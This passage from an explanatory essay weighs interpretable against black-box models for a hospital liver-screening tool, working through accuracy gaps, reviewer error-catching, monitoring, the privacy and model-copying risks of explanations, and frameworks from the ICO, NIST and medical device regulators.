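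### The baseline and the gap

The ICO's *Build your system to ensure you are able to extract relevant information* suggests assessing an organisation's existing technology as a baseline for anything more complex. Suppose the hospitals' current checklist finds 400 of the 500 ill people. It correctly clears 90% of the 9,500 healthy people (its specificity), so the other 950 have an unnecessary scan. At the same specificity, the best interpretable model finds 440 ill people (88%) and the best black box finds 450 (90%). Either model would find at least 40 more ill people than the checklist, but the black box would find only ten more than the interpretable model. If the hospitals kept using the checklist for a year while they debated which model to adopt, the delay would do more harm than choosing the wrong one.

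The comparison is fair only if the team has tried several kinds of readable model, tuned them as hard as the black box and removed columns that leak the outcome. A black box can also help improve the baseline. The ICO found that some banks and insurers train opaque "challenger" models to compare with their readable ones and to suggest better features, but keep the readable models for decisions about customers. It asks them to document this use, and to hold a challenger to the same standards of explanation once its results influence real decisions. The nurses would be using a black box if they saw a challenger's score beside the readable one, even if the team had documented it as a challenger.

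The team should then estimate how uncertain the gap is. Suppose both models find the same 425 patients, the black box alone finds another 25, the interpretable model alone finds another 15, and neither finds the remaining 35. The uncertainty comes from the 40 patients on whom the models disagree:

standard error = √(25 + 15 − 10²/500) ≈ 6.3 patients.

The 95% interval extends about twice that on either side, so the black box might find anywhere from 2 fewer to 22 more patients than the interpretable model. At the same rate of disagreement, the test would need about 765 ill patients, and so about 15,300 people in all, for the interval around an observed gap of two percentage points to exclude zero.

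The gap may also be concentrated in one group, which the average would not show. Suppose 100 of the ill people are over 75, and the black box finds 84 of them while the interpretable model finds 76. This group is a fifth of the ill but accounts for eight of the ten extra patients the black box finds. Chance could explain this in so small a group, but the interpretable model may also lack a pair term that involves age, and adding one might close most of the gap.

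Finally, the team runs both models, with their thresholds unchanged, on records from a hospital that supplied no training data. Suppose each model detects 420 of the 500 ill people there. The black box's detection rate has fallen by six percentage points and the interpretable model's by four, so the black box no longer detects more ill people. The team also needs to recheck specificity, which detection rates don't measure. If the black box's specificity had fallen from 90% to 87%, it would send 285 more healthy people for scans.

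### How many errors the reasons must catch

At the first hospital, the gap means ten more missed patients per 10,000 people screened. If early treatment prevents liver failure in one of every five patients found, those ten misses lead to two more cases of liver failure. A safety board can weigh two cases of liver failure against the benefits of readable reasons more easily than it can weigh two percentage points.

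Readable reasons offset the gap if they help reviewers find ten additional patients without dropping any whom the model found. The interpretable model misses 60 patients, so reviewers would have to catch one in six. That assumes that reviewers of the black box catch none of its 50 misses. If they would catch a share b anyway, the share r that reviewers of the interpretable model have to catch is given by

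60r − 50b = 10, so r = (10 + 50b)/60.

At b = 10%, they need to catch 25% of the misses, and at b = 20% they need 33%.

The nurses also have to check people who were not invited. All 60 missed patients are among the 8,610 people not invited under the interpretable model, fewer than 1% of whom are ill. If nurses check only the invitations, readable reasons may help them cancel unnecessary scans but cannot help them find missed patients. Suppose they review the 600 people who scored just below the threshold, and 24 of the missed patients are in that group. They would have to catch 10 of those 24, even if reviewers of the black box caught none. The experiments on explanations give little reason to expect such a large effect.

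At the new hospital, the interpretable model performs as well as the opaque one, so its reasons have no extra errors to offset. Any net gain from those reasons would favour the interpretable model. Even without a net gain, the hospital could use it to write accurate letters without missing more patients.

### Choosing a model and testing its reasons

The interpretable model is a sensible provisional choice, because the interval at the first hospital includes zero and there is no gap at the second. A hybrid would be worth trying if a large gap remained among people over 75. Before testing with users, the board should decide how many more missed patients it will accept in return for exact reasons, for example five per 10,000 after review. This is a value judgement, and making it early prevents anyone from adjusting the margin to suit the result.

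In the trial, nurses review borderline cases using either the interpretable model's score and its reasons or the black box's score alone. Suppose nurses who see the reasons catch 9 of the 24 borderline patients the interpretable model missed, nurses who see only the black box's score catch 5 of the 20 it missed, and both reviews lead to the same number of extra scans. If these proportions hold at the new hospital, the totals are as follows.

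| Per 10,000 people screened | First hospital: black box | First hospital: interpretable | New hospital: black box | New hospital: interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people found by the model | 450 | 440 | 420 | 420 |
| Missed, but close to the threshold | 20 | 24 | 32 | 32 |
| Recovered by reviewers | 5 | 9 | 8 | 12 |
| Total found | 455 | 449 | 428 | 432 |

If the tool will serve only the first hospital, the board should choose the black box, because the interpretable model's deficit of six patients exceeds the board's margin. If the group will screen equal numbers at both hospitals, the interpretable model is acceptable, because its average deficit is one patient per 10,000. The decision depends on where the hospitals plan to use the tool, and the board could not have learned this from a single test set.

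A real trial would need far more than 24 missed patients, so the team would have to find them in past records. Nurses may also behave differently when a quarter of the patients they review are ill than when 4% are, as in the borderline group. The team should therefore follow the trial with a pilot under ordinary conditions.

Han and colleagues, cited by Ramachandram and colleagues, found that lay people based their trust on how faithfully an explanation represented the model, whereas domain experts relied on how well it matched what they already believed. An experienced nurse might accept a wrong score that comes with a familiar reason. The trial should therefore include such cases, along with correct scores that have unexpected reasons.

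### Running the tool and reopening the choice

The tool should first run silently, scoring current patients while staff continue to use the checklist. From then on, the hospital should log each patient's inputs, the model version, the threshold, the score, the explanation and the reviewer's action. Without the inputs and model version, nobody can reproduce a disputed result, even if the model is readable.

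The people without invitations are the hardest to monitor. If the hospital scanned a random 500 of them, it would expect to find three or four ill people, too few to distinguish a doubled miss rate from bad luck. It would find about 12 ill people by scanning 300 of the 600 borderline people. For everyone else, the hospital can look for later diagnoses in its records, although these may take years to appear.

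An appeal should let a person correct a fact and have the score recalculated, or see a clinician who can order a scan. Human review is a poor safeguard if it is mostly a formality. *ICO's AI code of practice on the horizon*, by the law firm Reed Smith, describes an ICO report on recruitment that found human review of automated decisions was often inconsistent or superficial. The hospital can test its own review by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the nurses correct.

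The old checklist can serve as the fallback if staff keep practising with it and a named person is authorised to switch the tool off. Ramachandram and colleagues suggest that when the software that generates explanations fails, the system might continue with cached or simplified ones. That is reasonable in an emergency ward, but the screening programme should hold its letters until the software works again, because a letter that gives a patient someone else's cached reasons would be false.

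The hospitals should also agree in advance what will reopen the choice of model:

- a new hospital joins, or an existing one changes its blood analyser;
- the borderline sample contains twice as many ill people as expected;
- a challenger finds at least 15 more patients per 10,000 than the current model on the same records;
- the detection rates of two age groups differ by more than five percentage points;
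- twelve months have passed since the last comparison.

If the hospitals had chosen the black box, the list would also need a trigger for when a better readable model becomes available. Some risks will have no trigger because nobody can measure them. For example, a person who gets no invitation may feel falsely reassured and ignore her symptoms. In *Measure*, part of a practical companion to its risk framework, NIST asks organisations to document what they cannot or will not measure.

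### When no interpretable model is good enough

The same arithmetic leads to a different choice when the tool has to read the scans themselves. Suppose that among 500 ill people, a readable score based on a few measurements finds 300 and a neural network finds 450, at equal specificity. To match the network, reviewers using the readable score would have to catch 150 of the 200 patients it missed, or three in four. They are very unlikely to do that, even with readable reasons. The hospital should use the network and focus its design effort on limiting the harm from the network's errors.

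The ICO accepts that the most effective systems for classifying images, recognising speech or detecting anomalies in video are likely to be opaque, but it makes their use conditional on supplementary tools that explain the results well enough for the field. An assistant built on a language model may not meet that condition, because the reasons it writes can omit what determined its answer. In that case, its use has to rely mainly on other safeguards.

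Narrowing the scope reduces the number of errors and the harm each can do. The network might read only adult scans from the types of machine in its test data, and be used only to move suspicious scans to the front of the radiologist's queue. Since it cannot remove a scan from the queue, a miss delays a diagnosis rather than preventing it. A hospital could also limit a language-model assistant to answering staff questions from approved documents, with no access to the prescribing system.

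Independent checks test the model's output without relying on its explanation of that output. A radiologist can record a judgement of each scan before seeing the network's output. For the assistant, an ordinary program can confirm that a quoted passage appears in the cited document and that a dose is within the permitted range. The program cannot check whether a genuine quotation answers the question, so staff still have to read the passage.

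Staged release limits how many people an undiscovered fault can reach. If a system has a serious error rate of p, the chance that n independent cases contain no such error is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n. A pilot of 300 questions without a serious error rules out only rates above roughly 1%. If staff ask 10,000 questions a month, there could still be up to about 100 serious errors a month. To lower that limit to ten a month, the hospital needs about 3,000 questions without a serious error. The count must restart when the vendor replaces the model, so the contract should let the hospital decide when it changes versions.

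Incident review replaces some of what developers would otherwise learn by reading the model. Investigators can change parts of the input and rerun the case until they find what triggers the error, but only if they have the exact input, the documents the assistant retrieved and the same model version. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a summary of a meeting on "super intelligence" (SI) with more than 400 participants, lists evidence collection and the division of responsibilities between model developers, deploying organisations and users among the areas for further work. A hospital that rents its assistant should therefore settle in the contract who keeps the logs and who has to report an error.

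These measures reduce harm, but they do not give a patient reasons. If the assistant helped decide who receives a scarce treatment, a doctor would have to be able to justify each decision without relying on the assistant's output.

### What disclosure can cost

People who want to exploit the system can also use an explanation. If a bank announces that it investigates every transfer above $10,000, a fraudster can send two transfers of $6,000. Gaming is a serious risk when people can easily change a feature without changing the outcome it is supposed to predict. It hardly matters in the liver screening, since few people would want to falsify a blood test to get a scan. A bank can reduce the risk by relying on facts that are hard to fake, such as years of regular payments, and this may work better than secrecy.

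Explanations can also reveal other people's data. A prototype network that justifies a score by showing the most similar past patient may disclose that patient's record. Even a decision tree can do this if one of its leaves contains a single training patient and the tree reports the outcome there. Anyone who knows her age and prescriptions can then look up whether she had the disease. Requiring at least 20 patients in each leaf makes this much harder, but it also makes the tree less detailed.

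Finally, explanations make a model easier to copy. Take a linear model with 100 features. A competitor who sees only exact scores needs 101 well-chosen queries to solve for the 100 weights and the constant. If the company also returns marginal SHAP values, the contribution of feature i is

φᵢ = wᵢ × (xᵢ − average of xᵢ).

Subtracting the values for two cases removes the unknown average, so

wᵢ = (φᵢ − φᵢ′) / (xᵢ − xᵢ′).

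Two queries that differ in every feature therefore reveal all 100 weights, and either score then reveals the constant. A neural network is harder to copy, but each explanation still gives a competitor many numbers to learn from instead of one.

Secrecy offers less protection than this comparison may suggest, because 101 queries are also easy to make. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft NIST taxonomy of attacks, classifies attackers by their knowledge, capabilities, goals and objectives. A company can restrict attackers' capabilities by limiting the number of queries, and their knowledge by rounding contributions or listing only the main reasons. After such a change, it should retest the accuracy of its explanations.

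### Published frameworks and their record in practice

*Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw* (Herrera and Calderón, 2025) bases its framework, LoBOX ("Lack of Belief: Opacity and eXplainability"), on giving different people different explanations. Developers and auditors get technical explanations, while patients and applicants get plain reasons and a way to challenge the decision.

LoBOX has three stages. An organisation first removes accidental opacity, which comes from poor interfaces, missing documentation or secrecy. In one example, a welfare agency makes its refusals understandable by adding specific reasons, references to the rules and a route of appeal, without simplifying the algorithm. The organisation then bounds the remaining opacity with tools such as SHAP and LIME and with explicit limits on what the model may do. Where explanations are still inadequate, people have to rely on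 institutions, through audits, appeals and boards that can recommend suspending the model. Complaints and failures send the organisation back to an earlier stage.

LoBOX is most useful for deciding what to do when explanations fail. In its example of automated lending, similar applicants receive very different explanations, and the bank cannot trace a suspected bias to any one feature. The regulator responds by requiring published approval rates, an ombudsperson and recertification before the model changes. These measures work without anyone understanding the network. But LoBOX does not require an organisation to measure the accuracy gap before adopting the opaque model. The organisation turns to simpler or hybrid models only after oversight has exposed persistent problems, although a lender might have found a good readable model at the start.

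LoBOX also relies heavily on reviewers. In its medical example, a triage model gives low priority to a 62-year-old with chronic kidney disease, SHAP reveals a misleading pattern in the training data, and the doctor overrules the model. Experiments suggest that doctors will not do this reliably, and the framework sets no minimum for how often they must succeed. All its cases are hypothetical, and Herrera and Calderón describe it as a conceptual proposal that is not yet fully operational. They also acknowledge that trust in institutions varies widely between countries. LoBOX has little to offer where an institution has not earned trust, because it depends on people trusting the institution instead of understanding the model. The journal version, *Opacity as a feature, not a flaw* (Herrera Triguero and Calderón Cuadrado, 2026), keeps the same three stages.

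NIST published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in January 2023 and is now revising it. The framework organises the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Under it, an organisation can mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept a serious risk. This structure suits almost any system, but the hospitals would still have to decide for themselves whether ten missed patients are too many. NIST publishes examples of organisations that use the framework, which show that they find it workable but not that their systems do less harm.

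The ICO and Turing guidance is more specific about choosing a model. It advises organisations to avoid black boxes for social and demographic data, where discrimination is a particular concern, and is more open to them for biological or physical data. The liver screening uses both prescriptions and blood results, so this distinction does not settle which model to use. For such mixtures, the ICO asks organisations to consider bias as well as safety and performance, so the hospitals need to measure these themselves.

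The guidance has had a modest practical test. *Reflecting on the first year of the ‘Explaining decisions made with AI’* (Hackston, 2021) reports that the ICO consulted 56 organisations, which generally found the guidance clear and useful but long. Some thought it suited large organisations better than small ones. Nobody measured whether the people affected understood decisions any better. The guidance is not a statutory code, according to the ICO's *Explaining AI in practice*, and it has been under review since a new data law passed in June 2025. In November 2026, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described a code of practice on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

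Medical device regulation has been used the most in practice. In 2021, the American, Canadian and British regulators issued ten guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. The principles ask developers to consider whether people can interpret the outputs, and to concentrate on how well the person and the model perform together. They also call for tests under clinically relevant conditions and for monitoring after release. They do not require an interpretable model, although Ramachandram and colleagues describe American guidance as emphasising the need for interpretable AI. By 2025, the American regulator had authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI. That number is weak evidence about whether explanations help patients, because the principles are not binding and many manufacturers reached the market by showing that their device was similar to an earlier product.

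American device law also lets a manufacturer submit a change control plan with its device, stating which modifications it intends to make, how it will test each one and what risks they carry. Once the regulator has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The plan covers only changes to the device, so a hospital still needs its own triggers for changes in its patients and equipment.
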